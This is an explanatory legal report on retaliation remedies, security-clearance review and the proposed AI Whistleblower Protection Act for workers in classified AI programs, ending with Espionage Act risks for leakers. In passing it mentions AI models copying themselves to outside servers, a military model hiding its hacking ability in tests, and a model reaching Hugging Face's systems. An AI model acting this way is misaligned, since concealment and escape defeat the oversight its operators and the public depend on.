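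The remedies for an employee who proves retaliation depend on the route the complaint takes. Section 3234 sets no amount of money. Under Obama's directive, an inspector general can recommend reinstatement, back pay, legal costs and damages, but the employee receives none of the money unless the agency agrees to pay.

| Situation | What the agency must prove to win | Who has the last word | Compensation |
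|---|---|---|---|
| Defense or Energy Department civil servant loses a job | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court | Back pay, legal costs and damages, with no fixed cap |
| Contractor's employee outside intelligence work loses a job | The same | Federal court, with a jury if requested | Back pay, legal costs and damages |
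| Intelligence agency employee loses a job | Unsettled, though Congress pointed to the civil service rules | Agency head | Whatever the agency agrees to pay |
| Civilian or contractor's employee loses a clearance | A preponderance of the evidence, with "utmost deference" to the agency on the threat | Agency head, or the Director of National Intelligence on appeal | Back pay and damages of up to $300,000 |

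### Why courts seldom review clearances

The protections in the first two rows of the table are fairly strong, but a manager can often get around them by targeting the employee's security clearance instead. A 1988 case that did not involve a whistleblower made this possible.

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and his past drinking. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy could not reassign him and dismissed him in 1983. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the main question was whether the Board could review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

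In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review an agency's reasons for denying a security clearance when an employee appeals a dismissal that resulted from the denial. The Board may check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied it and followed the proper procedure, and whether a transfer to a nonsensitive job was feasible. A classified AI program would probably resemble the naval base where Egan worked, which had no uncleared job to transfer him to.

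Justice Blackmun's majority opinion best states the executive's case for this discretion. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether a person might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure. Officials may base it on something that isn't the person's fault, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun thought that an outside body without expertise could not judge such a prediction or decide how much risk was acceptable. The rules also require officials to grant a clearance only when this is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubtful cases should end in denial. If an agency had to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, some doubtful cases would end in approval.

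The argument is strong for advanced AI. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has taken nearly everything of value in it. An agency that suspects a researcher of planning this can't wait for proof, and it may not want to show its evidence to a board.

Justice White, dissenting, answered that Congress had already given agencies a special procedure for removing people on national security grounds without outside review. An agency that wanted to avoid review by the Board could use that procedure, but would then have to give the employee an internal hearing. White saw no reason to think the Board would be careless about security, since it already judged employees' loyalty and trustworthiness in other dismissals and could inspect secret documents in private. He warned that under the majority's rule, an employee labeled a security risk on false allegations could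 not demand a hearing to contest them.

Critics have since argued that courts and officials read too much into the decision. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, notes that the Court had agreed to decide only what Congress had authorized the Board to do. The Justice Department itself, in its brief, called the issue one of "statutory construction". Blackmun did write that the President's control over secrets comes mainly from the Constitution, but added that courts are traditionally reluctant to intervene in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher concludes that Congress could order a review of clearance decisions. Executive officials have cited the same opinion to argue that the President's power over clearances is exclusive, as a Justice Department official did before the Senate in 2003.

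Fisher's reading of the opinion is better, because the words about Congress would be pointless if Congress had no say. But Congress has never used this power to send clearance disputes to the Board or the courts, so for now the disagreement makes little difference to an employee.

### From Egan to whistleblowers

In 1999 the Merit Systems Protection Board held that it could not review the revocation of a clearance, even when the employee called it a reprisal for whistleblowing. A retaliation case raises a different question from Egan's, because a judge might be able to decide whether a manager acted out of revenge without deciding whether the employee was a security risk, but the Board rejected this distinction. It agreed with the Defense and Justice Departments and the Office of Personnel Management. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel was the only federal agency to argue for review, and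 its head, Elaine Kaplan, called the result a "loophole".

Other courts have extended *Egan* further. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit refused to review a defense contractor employee's loss of her clearance. *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes two appeals courts that refused to hear federal employees' discrimination and retaliation claims arising from revoked clearances. The Fifth Circuit later refused to hear a contractor's former employee who had sued for retaliation under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A court could also refuse to hear an engineer who lost a clearance on a Pentagon AI contract, even though the engineer would have a right to a jury trial in an ordinary retaliation case.

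The courts still allow some narrow claims. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington allowed a discrimination-law claim against colleagues who, out of prejudice or revenge, gave security officials information they knew to be false. An AI researcher could argue by analogy that *Egan* should not protect a program director who invents a security violation, but would have to prove that the director was lying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* explains that courts have also disagreed about claims that a clearance decision violated the Constitution.

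### What section 3341(j) offers instead

In 2014 Congress gave people who lose a clearance a remedy inside the executive branch. Section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code bars officials from denying, suspending or revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. It covers contractors' employees and civilians throughout the executive branch, including the FBI. Unlike section 3234, it does not exclude people in policy-influencing posts.

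It also covers "access determinations", which Congress defined to include whether a person has a need to know. This could help a researcher who keeps a Top Secret clearance but loses access to the AI program's compartment. A program director can remove that access quietly, without accusing the researcher of anything. But the definition combines need to know with eligibility for classified information, so an agency could argue that a decision about need to know alone falls outside it.

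The list of protected recipients is shorter for clearance actions than for job actions. It includes supervisors, the agency head, inspectors general and the Director of National Intelligence, and it covers complaints to Congress that follow the ICWPA procedure. It does not separately list the intelligence committees or their members. Under another clause, nothing in the list authorizes action against the clearance of an employee who "lawfully discloses information to Congress", but a researcher who followed the ICWPA procedure would not have to depend on how an agency interprets that clause.

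The employee has 90 days to appeal within the agency, or longer with a good excuse. An inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report to the agency head. The employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the decision being appealed. The agency still wins if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. In judging this, whoever decides the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat to national security.

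That phrase could create an exception so broad that the rule protects almost no one. In the researcher's case, the agency might say that rerunning the test without permission showed an unwillingness to follow security procedures. An inspector general could still find that nobody raised this concern until after the complaint, or that colleagues who did the same kept their clearances. But if the agency insists that the researcher is a serious risk, the inspector general has to start by assuming the agency is right.

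An employee who loses can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence within 60 days and may also ask for an external review panel. Congress ruled out lawsuits over the merits of a clearance decision and declined to provide for judicial review of the appeals. The exception for special national security dismissals also applies here.

Timing favors the agency too. It can suspend a clearance for up to a year while it investigates, and the employee can't appeal the suspension. The agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that the extension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. A one-year suspension, a 180-day inspector general's investigation, a 270-day panel review and the agency head's 90 days to respond add up to about two and a half years, not counting waits for decisions in between. By then the agency would probably have replaced the model that worried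 the researcher.

Agencies are supposed to let employees keep their government employment while they appeal, "to the extent practicable". In a program where all the work is classified, that might mean paying them to stay at home. A contractor has less reason to keep paying someone who cannot enter the building.

A dispute over a clearance can also split one act of retaliation into two cases. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a page on the inspectors general's shared website, directs complaints about clearances to the agency's inspector general, while most federal employees take other complaints elsewhere. A Defense Department tester who loses a clearance and then a job would complain to the inspector general about the clearance and to the Office of Special Counsel about the job. If the clearance complaint fails, the job complaint may fail too, because the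 Board has to accept that the tester no longer qualifies for the job.

### What losing a clearance costs an AI researcher

Federal agencies share a database of clearance decisions, so another agency considering the researcher for a job would see the revocation. Agencies normally have to accept one another's clearances, which makes it easy to move between classified jobs, but the researcher would no longer have one. Contractors face the same rules, so an AI company could not put the researcher on its classified projects.

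A skilled AI researcher who faces retaliation can still find work outside government, often for more money, which is not true of many intelligence officers. But retaliation damages the career they have built. Someone who has spent ten years testing military models may be unable to describe any of that work to a new employer, and can no longer help with the problem that prompted the complaint. The $300,000 cap on damages is less than some AI companies pay a researcher in a year.

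The loss may be worse for the program. Few people have both the technical skill to test advanced models and permission to see the secret ones. If one of them loses a clearance after reporting a danger, the others will probably notice, even if the agency had a good reason.

### How retaliation complaints have turned out

The most detailed figures on outcomes come from an internal review that the government never published. In October 2016 the intelligence community inspector general's office sent six inspectors to examine how six agencies handled retaliation complaints. They interviewed staff, collected the agencies' manuals and counted cases. POGO first reported the review's existence in 2017, according to its *Key Intel Whistleblower Official Fired as Spy Agencies Face Oversight Crisis*. The Daily Beast obtained unclassified memos with the numbers and published them in February 2018.

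The six agencies received 190 allegations of retaliation from 2010 through 2016. Their inspectors general investigated 61 and found 57 of those unsubstantiated. They upheld one, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, after 742 days. The remaining three were presumably unfinished, and one complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

| Agency | Allegations | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 |
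| NSA | 56 | 12 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 |
| Other three agencies combined | 22 | 17 |

Some of the 189 people who did not succeed must have had weak complaints, and a few of the years covered came before Obama's directive. The CIA also sent 21 of its cases to other offices, mainly the one that handles discrimination. It is harder to explain why the NSA investigated only about a fifth of the complaints it received. The reviewers found that the agencies had no clear standard for these investigations and were unsure even how much proof to require. One memorandum concluded that the directive had not changed how agencies protected people.

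The review has an obvious weakness: one of its six inspectors, Pars, was suing the CIA for retaliation and had not told his superiors. When they found out in April 2017, Wayne Stone, the office's acting head, removed him and stopped the project. Stone had reason to worry about a conflict of interest, and a source told The Daily Beast that Pars had written a critical memorandum that POGO quoted. But the case counts came from the agencies' own records, and Rob Johnson, the office's former deputy head, broadly confirmed the findings. He said one inspector could hardly have distorted a report based on figures that others could check. There had also been pressure for a favorable report, which the office's general counsel hoped would help the directive survive a change of president, according to a memorandum of an early meeting.

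The figures are therefore probably sound, though they are now about ten years old. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later reviewed complaints of every kind at six intelligence inspector general offices. The offices received 5,794 complaints in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations. The average time to close a case ranged from 113 to 410 days across the offices. Four offices aimed to finish within 180 days, while the other two, including the intelligence community's own inspector general, had no general target. GAO did not report how many people had proved retaliation, so its figures cannot show whether employees' chances of proving it have improved. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) urged the FBI and the Justice Department to make FBI employees more aware of their rights.

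The first case to reach an external panel shows that the system can produce a sanction. An NSA employee who had reported wasteful spending on a conference accused George Ellard, the agency's inspector general, of retaliating. The Defense Department's inspector general rejected the claim, but the panel reversed that decision, and the NSA's director removed Ellard from the post. POGO reports that another review cleared Ellard, who stayed at the agency in a different job. According to The Daily Beast, the case soured other inspectors general on the directive because they had expected the first person found to have violated it to be a manager.

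### The independence of the people who decide

Intelligence staff depend on inspectors general at nearly every stage, from the first investigation to the external panel. The 2016 reviewers found that these offices had reasons to avoid retaliation cases. Some investigators said the cases took too much time. The offices measured their performance mostly by money saved, and a successful retaliation claim costs the government money. An inspector general who wants to rule against an agency head must also consider that the President can remove either of them.

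President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including those of the State Department and the Defense Department. The Defense Department office, then led by Robert Storch, handles complaints from military contractors' staff and shares responsibility for those from the NSA. Both offices are among the eleven that can supply members for an external panel.

A 2022 law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with detailed reasons specific to the case. Trump gave no notice. Eight of the inspectors general he dismissed sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that he had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice requirement may still embarrass a president who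 ignores it, but the ruling suggests that it will not keep an inspector general in office.

Vacancies also weaken the system, though less visibly. An acting official ran the intelligence community inspector general's office until Fox was confirmed in October 2025. That official had to handle the complaint about Gabbard and decide whether other employees would get an external panel. Acting heads have the job's legal powers, but they may hope for a permanent appointment or fear being replaced quickly.

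Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have similar worries about their own route. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who led the Office of Special Counsel, and Cathy Harris, a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. Dellinger gave up his lawsuit after an appeals court let his dismissal take effect, and in December 2025 the same court upheld Harris's removal. The Board lacked enough members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, and again for about six months in 2025. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases during both gaps, but if an agency lost and appealed to the Board, the employee had to wait for a final decision until the Board could rule again.

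## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would and would not cover

An engineer whose AI company has no federal contract may have no federal protection for raising a safety concern. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would give that engineer protection and possibly a jury trial. It would probably do nothing for government employees in a classified AI program. Contractors' staff could gain more, but secrecy would make their new rights hard to use.

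### What an employee could report, and to whom

The bill protects reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be any breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. As under the Whistleblower Protection Act, the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that what they report qualifies.

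An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire "emerging" AI technology, meaning a system at or above the state of the art. The lapse counts even if nobody has broken a law or stolen anything. But it must allow acquisition "by a person", so the risk that a model might copy itself to an outside server would not clearly qualify. An employee would do better to report that risk as a danger.

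The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone else they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or stop the problem. The bill would also protect testimony and help with official investigations, but not reports to journalists or outside experts.

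### Complaints, courts and compensation

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedure for airline workers in section 42121(b) of title 49. The burdens of proof are the same as in a civil service case, so the employer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not blown the whistle.

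If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the employee delayed the case in bad faith. If the department rules in time, the employee can only ask an appeals court to review the decision.

The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an explanation of the bill with a petition attached, therefore describes a minimum of three years to file a claim. But the airline law gives workers only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, and the bill adopts that law's procedure without setting a different limit. An employee who waited two years might still be within the deadline to sue but too late to file the Labor Department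 complaint that has to come first.

An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not provide for punitive damages, although the National Whistleblower Center argues that double back pay serves a similar purpose. The bill also offers no rewards for information, unlike the program for people who report securities fraud.

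No contract or condition of employment could remove an employee's rights under the Act, and a company could not force the employee into arbitration before they seek relief.

### Why private AI workers need it

Federal protection for private employees depends heavily on what they report. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, most federal whistleblower laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only illegal acts, with New York an exception. An engineer who reports that a company misled investors about a safety test can rely on a federal law, but one who reports only that the model is dangerous probably cannot.

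The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, traces the bill to the 2024 dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Senator Chris Coons's office says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that such agreements discourage people from telling the federal government, including Congress, about problems. The Senate sponsors were Republicans Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460.

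In June 2025, 22 organizations wrote to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, in support of the bill. They included Encode AI, the National Consumers League and the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers. In the letter, which Senator Chuck Grassley's office published, they argued that insiders had often revealed conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal.

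Cassidy's committee has jurisdiction over the bill but has not acted on it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page from June 2026, shows no action since the day of introduction and only one cosponsor among the committee's 23 members. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed no hearing or vote in July. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless its sponsors get it into another law first.

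### What its supporters want to change

The most detailed criticism comes from supporters of the bill. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reviews it clause by clause and objects most to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The existing Whistleblower Protection Act protects a report of the danger itself. Under the bill, an employee might also have to show that the response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response as a defense. It is unclear what "appropriately" means here, because no federal whistleblower law has used the phrase.

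They are right to want it deleted, and the timing of a report makes the problem worse. If an engineer discovers a danger and tells a supervisor the same afternoon, nobody has yet had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill might protect the engineer's second warning but not the first. A court could avoid that odd result, but the engineer would have to give the first warning without knowing whether it would.

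Gitau and colleagues would also cover breaches of state AI laws, and protect people who refuse an illegal order or help a colleague make a report. They would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and they would presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. They also propose protecting foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer, but this would matter little in classified work because the government normally gives clearances only to citizens.

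In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch concentrated on three gaps in the bill. One is that it makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but does not forbid companies to write them. An employee who doesn't know that the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats the mere use of such an agreement as a violation of its Rule 21F-17. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI, though they admit that companies subject to the SEC's rule keep writing these agreements.

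The bill also leaves out unpaid testers, because an "employer" has to pay the worker. A laboratory could therefore cut off an unpaid academic who found something embarrassing in its model. Staff of independent testing organizations have a similar problem, because the laboratory whose conduct worries them does not pay them.

The remaining gap concerns equity, the shares or similar stakes that make up much of an AI researcher's pay. It is unclear whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee has not yet earned outright. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for one year would come to between about $480,000 and $625,000. That is roughly one year's ordinary pay, so the doubling would do little to deter the company, and the employee could still lose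 any rise in the value of the shares.

### Whether the government is an "employer"

No court has interpreted the bill, and its sponsors have described it as a law for AI companies. How it would apply to a classified program must therefore be inferred from its wording and from cases about other laws.

The bill defines an employer as "any person" who pays the worker and engages in commerce or in an activity that affects commerce. It gives examples, including officers, contractors, companies and any "other individual or entity". A federal agency could fit this definition, since it is an entity in the ordinary sense and pays its staff, but courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied this presumption to a patent law and held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could use a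 procedure for challenging patents.

Sovereign immunity is a larger obstacle. Nobody can sue the federal government for money without its consent, and the Supreme Court held in *Lane v. Peña* (1996) that Congress must give that consent unmistakably in the text of a statute. The word "entity" at the end of a list is a weak basis for finding such consent.

The AI bill lacks the explicit language that Congress has used in other laws to cover federal agencies. In *Department of Agriculture Rural Development v. Kirtz* (2024), the Supreme Court let a borrower sue a federal agency over a false credit report because the credit reporting law defines "person" to include a "government or governmental subdivision or agency". In 2005, Congress named the Energy Department as an employer in the law that protects nuclear whistleblowers.

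The bill's definition of an artificial system determines which technology is covered but does not determine who can be a defendant. The definition includes AI that is part of an "agency business process". A government employee could cite this phrase because it suggests that the drafters had government systems in view, but they appear to have taken the definition from a 2022 law on federal agencies' use of AI.

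The bill would therefore probably not protect a Defense Department civil servant, an Army officer or the NSA researcher from their own agencies. The researcher could try to sue the program director personally, since the definition mentions officers and employees, but the director does not pay the researcher's salary. Congress could fix this by adding federal agencies to the definition, but it would also have to decide how the new remedy fits with the separate systems it has built for intelligence staff.

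### Staff of companies with classified contracts

For contractors' staff, the bill's wording is much more promising. A company that pays an engineer to work on a classified AI project is a "person" engaged in commerce, and the bill, unlike the ordinary contractor laws, has no exception for intelligence work. An engineer on an NSA contract, who now depends on procedures set by the President, could become able to take a claim to a jury.

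Coverage under the bill would depend on who pays the worker, so it wouldn't matter whether the Pentagon used an "other transaction" or whether the company had a federal contract at all. Staff of most national laboratories would qualify too. If an AI executive is also an Army reserve officer, the bill could cover a pay cut by the company, which section 1034 does not.

The bill may also let contractors' staff report the government's failures, because it does not specify who must have failed to respond to the danger. If agency officials ignored a bad test result, a company engineer could report this to the intelligence committees, and the company could not lawfully punish the engineer for it.

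A company would have two good arguments against such a claim. One is that Congress wrote section 3234 specifically for intelligence contractors and deliberately kept enforcement inside the executive branch, so a general law on AI workers should not override it. A court might accept this, because the AI bill does not mention section 3234. S. 874, the pending contractor bill, avoids this problem by expressly naming intelligence elements within the Defense Department, according to its text on BillSponsor.

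If a government program manager demanded that the engineer leave the project, the company could also argue that it acted because of that demand and not because of the report. The contractor laws address such requests directly, but the AI bill does not. The engineer would have to persuade the Labor Department or a jury that the company could have moved them to other work instead of dismissing them.

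| Worker | Would the bill probably apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant or intelligence agency employee | No | The government is probably not a "person" |
| Service member | No, for punishment by the military | The same |
| Employee of a national laboratory's private operator | Yes | A private organization pays the worker |
| Contractor's employee on an intelligence project | Yes, unless section 3234 takes priority | The bill has no intelligence exception |
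| AI company employee with no federal contract involved | Yes | Coverage does not depend on a contract |
| Unpaid outside tester | No | Nobody pays the worker |

### "Lawful act" and classified information

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, a phrase that also appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. The bill never mentions classified information, so a court would have to decide whether an engineer may lawfully give classified test results to the recipients it lists.

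An engineer could argue that Congress made it lawful to include classified information in these reports by naming "any Member of Congress" as a recipient, since members need no clearance. The engineer could also argue that a right to report dangers to national security is of little use if the report must leave out the classified facts.

The opposing argument is stronger. If naming a recipient were enough to make a disclosure lawful, the word "lawful" would add almost nothing. The word more naturally refers to other laws, including the Espionage Act, which makes it a crime to give national defense information to someone who is not entitled to receive it. A court would also hesitate to find that Congress had used a bill about employment at AI companies to settle its long dispute with the President over secrets.

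On this reading, an engineer who gave classified logs to a senator outside the relevant committees, or to a regulator without the right clearance, could lose the bill's protection and might face prosecution. It's also hard to say which regulator would be "appropriate" for a secret government program, since no outside agency regulates such programs.

The bill's list also fits classified work badly because it does not name inspectors general, who are usually the safest people to tell. An engineer could reasonably argue that an inspector general's office is a law enforcement agency because it employs criminal investigators, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding inspectors general to the list.

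The bill's limits on internal reports are an even more practical problem. The engineer's supervisor at the company may not have access to the compartment. The government manager who runs the project has access but works for a different employer, and the bill's clause on internal reports covers only reports to people who work for the engineer's own company. The bill therefore might not protect an engineer who took a bad test result straight to that manager. Section 3234 would still protect that report if the customer was the NSA.

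The bill would work best for an unclassified report that refers a member of Congress to an inspector general for the details, but even such a report could reveal a program whose existence is secret.

The ban on waiving rights would not release anyone from a government secrecy agreement, because it preserves the rights in the bill, which extend only to lawful acts. Gitau and colleagues accept a similar limit. They want to protect employees who go public after other channels fail, but would not protect disclosures of classified information.

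### Whether a claim could be tried

Suppose a company fires an engineer two weeks after the engineer lawfully reports to the House intelligence committee. The engineer would first have to write an unclassified complaint to the Labor Department, whose investigators may not have access to the program. The department's hearing rules let its judges protect classified evidence but do not let them force an agency to give anyone access to a compartment.

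If the case reached court, the government could intervene and claim the state secrets privilege, even though the engineer had sued only the company. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), an appeals court dismissed a suit against a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret detention program because it concluded that any trial would risk exposing secrets. Employment cases can be dismissed for the same reason. In *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005), another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a CIA officer's race discrimination suit.

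Some retaliation cases would require little classified evidence. If an engineer made a report on Monday, a manager sent an angry message on Tuesday, and the company fired the engineer on Friday, a jury could learn all of this without knowing what the model did. But the engineer would also have to show that they reasonably believed there was a danger, and the proof might be in classified test logs. The company could agree not to contest that point, but it would have little reason to if contesting it might end the lawsuit.

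If the engineer lost their clearance, the company would have a simpler defense, because under *Egan* a court would probably refuse to review why they had lost it. The bill does not mention clearances, so it would be hard to argue that Congress had specifically provided for that review.

The engineer might still have a claim over what the company itself did. Companies with cleared staff have to tell the government about conduct that raises security concerns, and a vindictive manager could abuse that duty by inventing an accusation, which would fit the bill's ban on discriminating "in any other manner". As in *Rattigan*, the engineer would probably have to prove that the manager was lying. Even if the engineer won, money would be a more realistic remedy than reinstatement, because the engineer could not return to a classified job without a clearance.

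### The amendment to the defense bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route. They offered an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill with protections that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the Act's. The Congressional Record for June 24 lists it as amendment 6115 to S. 4784, which the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", a routine step that leaves an amendment available for a later vote.

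Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors as well as employees. But S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the change may be smaller than they suggest.

The Senate still had not passed its defense bill by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare the House-passed bill only with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The amendment's best remaining chance is for negotiators to add it to the year-end spending and defense package. Its supporters cannot count on that, since it was not in the committee's bill and the Senate never adopted it on the floor.

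Draft language from the House's work on the defense bill would suit classified programs better in one respect. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the proposal, which would create a Defense Department program to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The department would have to set up a process for protected disclosures, with procedures for handling classified information. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act leaves open how to deliver a secret report safely.

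The draft offers much less protection against retaliation. Someone who reports in good faith would not face "adverse contract action" on the basis of the report alone. This helps a company that fears losing its contract, but not clearly an employee whose company fires them. The word "alone" would also let an official combine the report with some other complaint about the contractor to justify such action.

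### Other federal proposals

Three other proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would regulate the companies that build frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none was law as of December 4, 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Public debate has focused on testing, containment and the power to block dangerous models, with little attention to employees. For example, Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new language on containment after an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems.

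These proposals could still change what a whistleblower can report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers any breach of federal law connected with AI, so it becomes more useful with each binding rule that Congress passes. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and releasing one without approval would be an obvious AI violation. The revised FRONTIER Act would add fewer clear violations because it would set no binding federal safety standards.

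The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the evaluators were federal employees, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not cover them, even though they would work beside covered company staff and see the same test results. They would have to rely on the rules for their own agency.

### California's law and the risk of losing it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already protects some of the people the federal bill is meant for. It covers employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law leaves out contractors and most other staff, and a report about danger has to concern a catastrophic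 risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better because it would protect more people for a wider range of reports while respecting companies' legitimate interest in secrecy. SB 53 is also limited for classified work because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

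The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, contains the same exclusion. The draft would require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and would license outside bodies to audit them. If a developer's model created a serious risk only through the government's lawful use of it, that risk would not count as catastrophic. A government-run project would probably not be a "frontier developer" either, because the definition requires more than $50 million in gross revenue, and agencies get most of their money from Congress.

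The draft has its own section against retaliation, but another section would replace state laws on the development of AI models with federal rules. In a December 2025 letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published, a coalition of whistleblower groups warned Congress against overriding state AI laws, arguing that this would remove safety standards as well as protections for AI workers. The standards matter because most whistleblower laws protect reports of broken rules, and an employee cannot report the breach of a rule that Congress has abolished.

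Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft for other reasons within two weeks of its release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI. If Congress adopted the draft's replacement of state laws but not its section against retaliation, some AI company employees in California would have less protection than they have now.

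## What happens when someone goes outside the authorized channels

If the researcher gives the test results to a reporter, no whistleblower law applies, and the researcher may go to prison. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change this. No American leaker has ever been acquitted by showing that the public needed to know.

### What the Espionage Act forbids

No single American law makes every release of classified information a crime. Prosecutors mostly rely on the Espionage Act of 1917, which is older than the modern classification system and protects "national defense information". Courts read that term broadly, according to *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023). The information doesn't need a classification marking, but the government must have held it closely, and its release must be potentially damaging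 to the United States or useful to a foreign country. Test results showing that a military AI model hides its hacking ability would almost certainly qualify.

The provision most likely to apply is section 793(d) of title 18, which covers people who lawfully have national defense information and willfully give it to someone "not entitled to receive it". That can include a reporter or a university scientist asked for a second opinion. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offense.

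The Act treats documents and conversations differently. If the researcher hands over the test logs, prosecutors have to prove only that the researcher acted willfully, which courts have often taken to mean knowing that the act was illegal. If the researcher only describes the test, prosecutors must also prove that the researcher had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. This extra requirement helps the defense only a little, because someone with a clearance can hardly claim to be unaware of what a release might do. One judge went further and required proof of bad faith in a 2006 case against two lobbyists, but later courts have not followed him.

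Other laws fill some of the gaps. Taking classified papers home without permission can bring five years in prison, even if nobody else sees them. Section 798 protects secrets about codes and intercepted communications, which would matter for an NSA model. The Atomic Energy Act protects information about nuclear weapons, and could cover the logs of a test in which testers asked a model to help design one.

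A leaker also cannot count on staying anonymous. Investigators have obtained reporters' phone and email records in several leak cases. In 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a rule that had mostly stopped the Justice Department from demanding such records.

### Why a good motive is no defense

Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet ship to a British defense magazine. He said he wanted Americans to see the Soviet threat and support a larger defense budget, while prosecutors said he wanted money and a job. A jury convicted him in 1985. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Morison* (1988), holding that his stated motive did not negate his intent and that the First Amendment does not protect employees who give secrets to the press. President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

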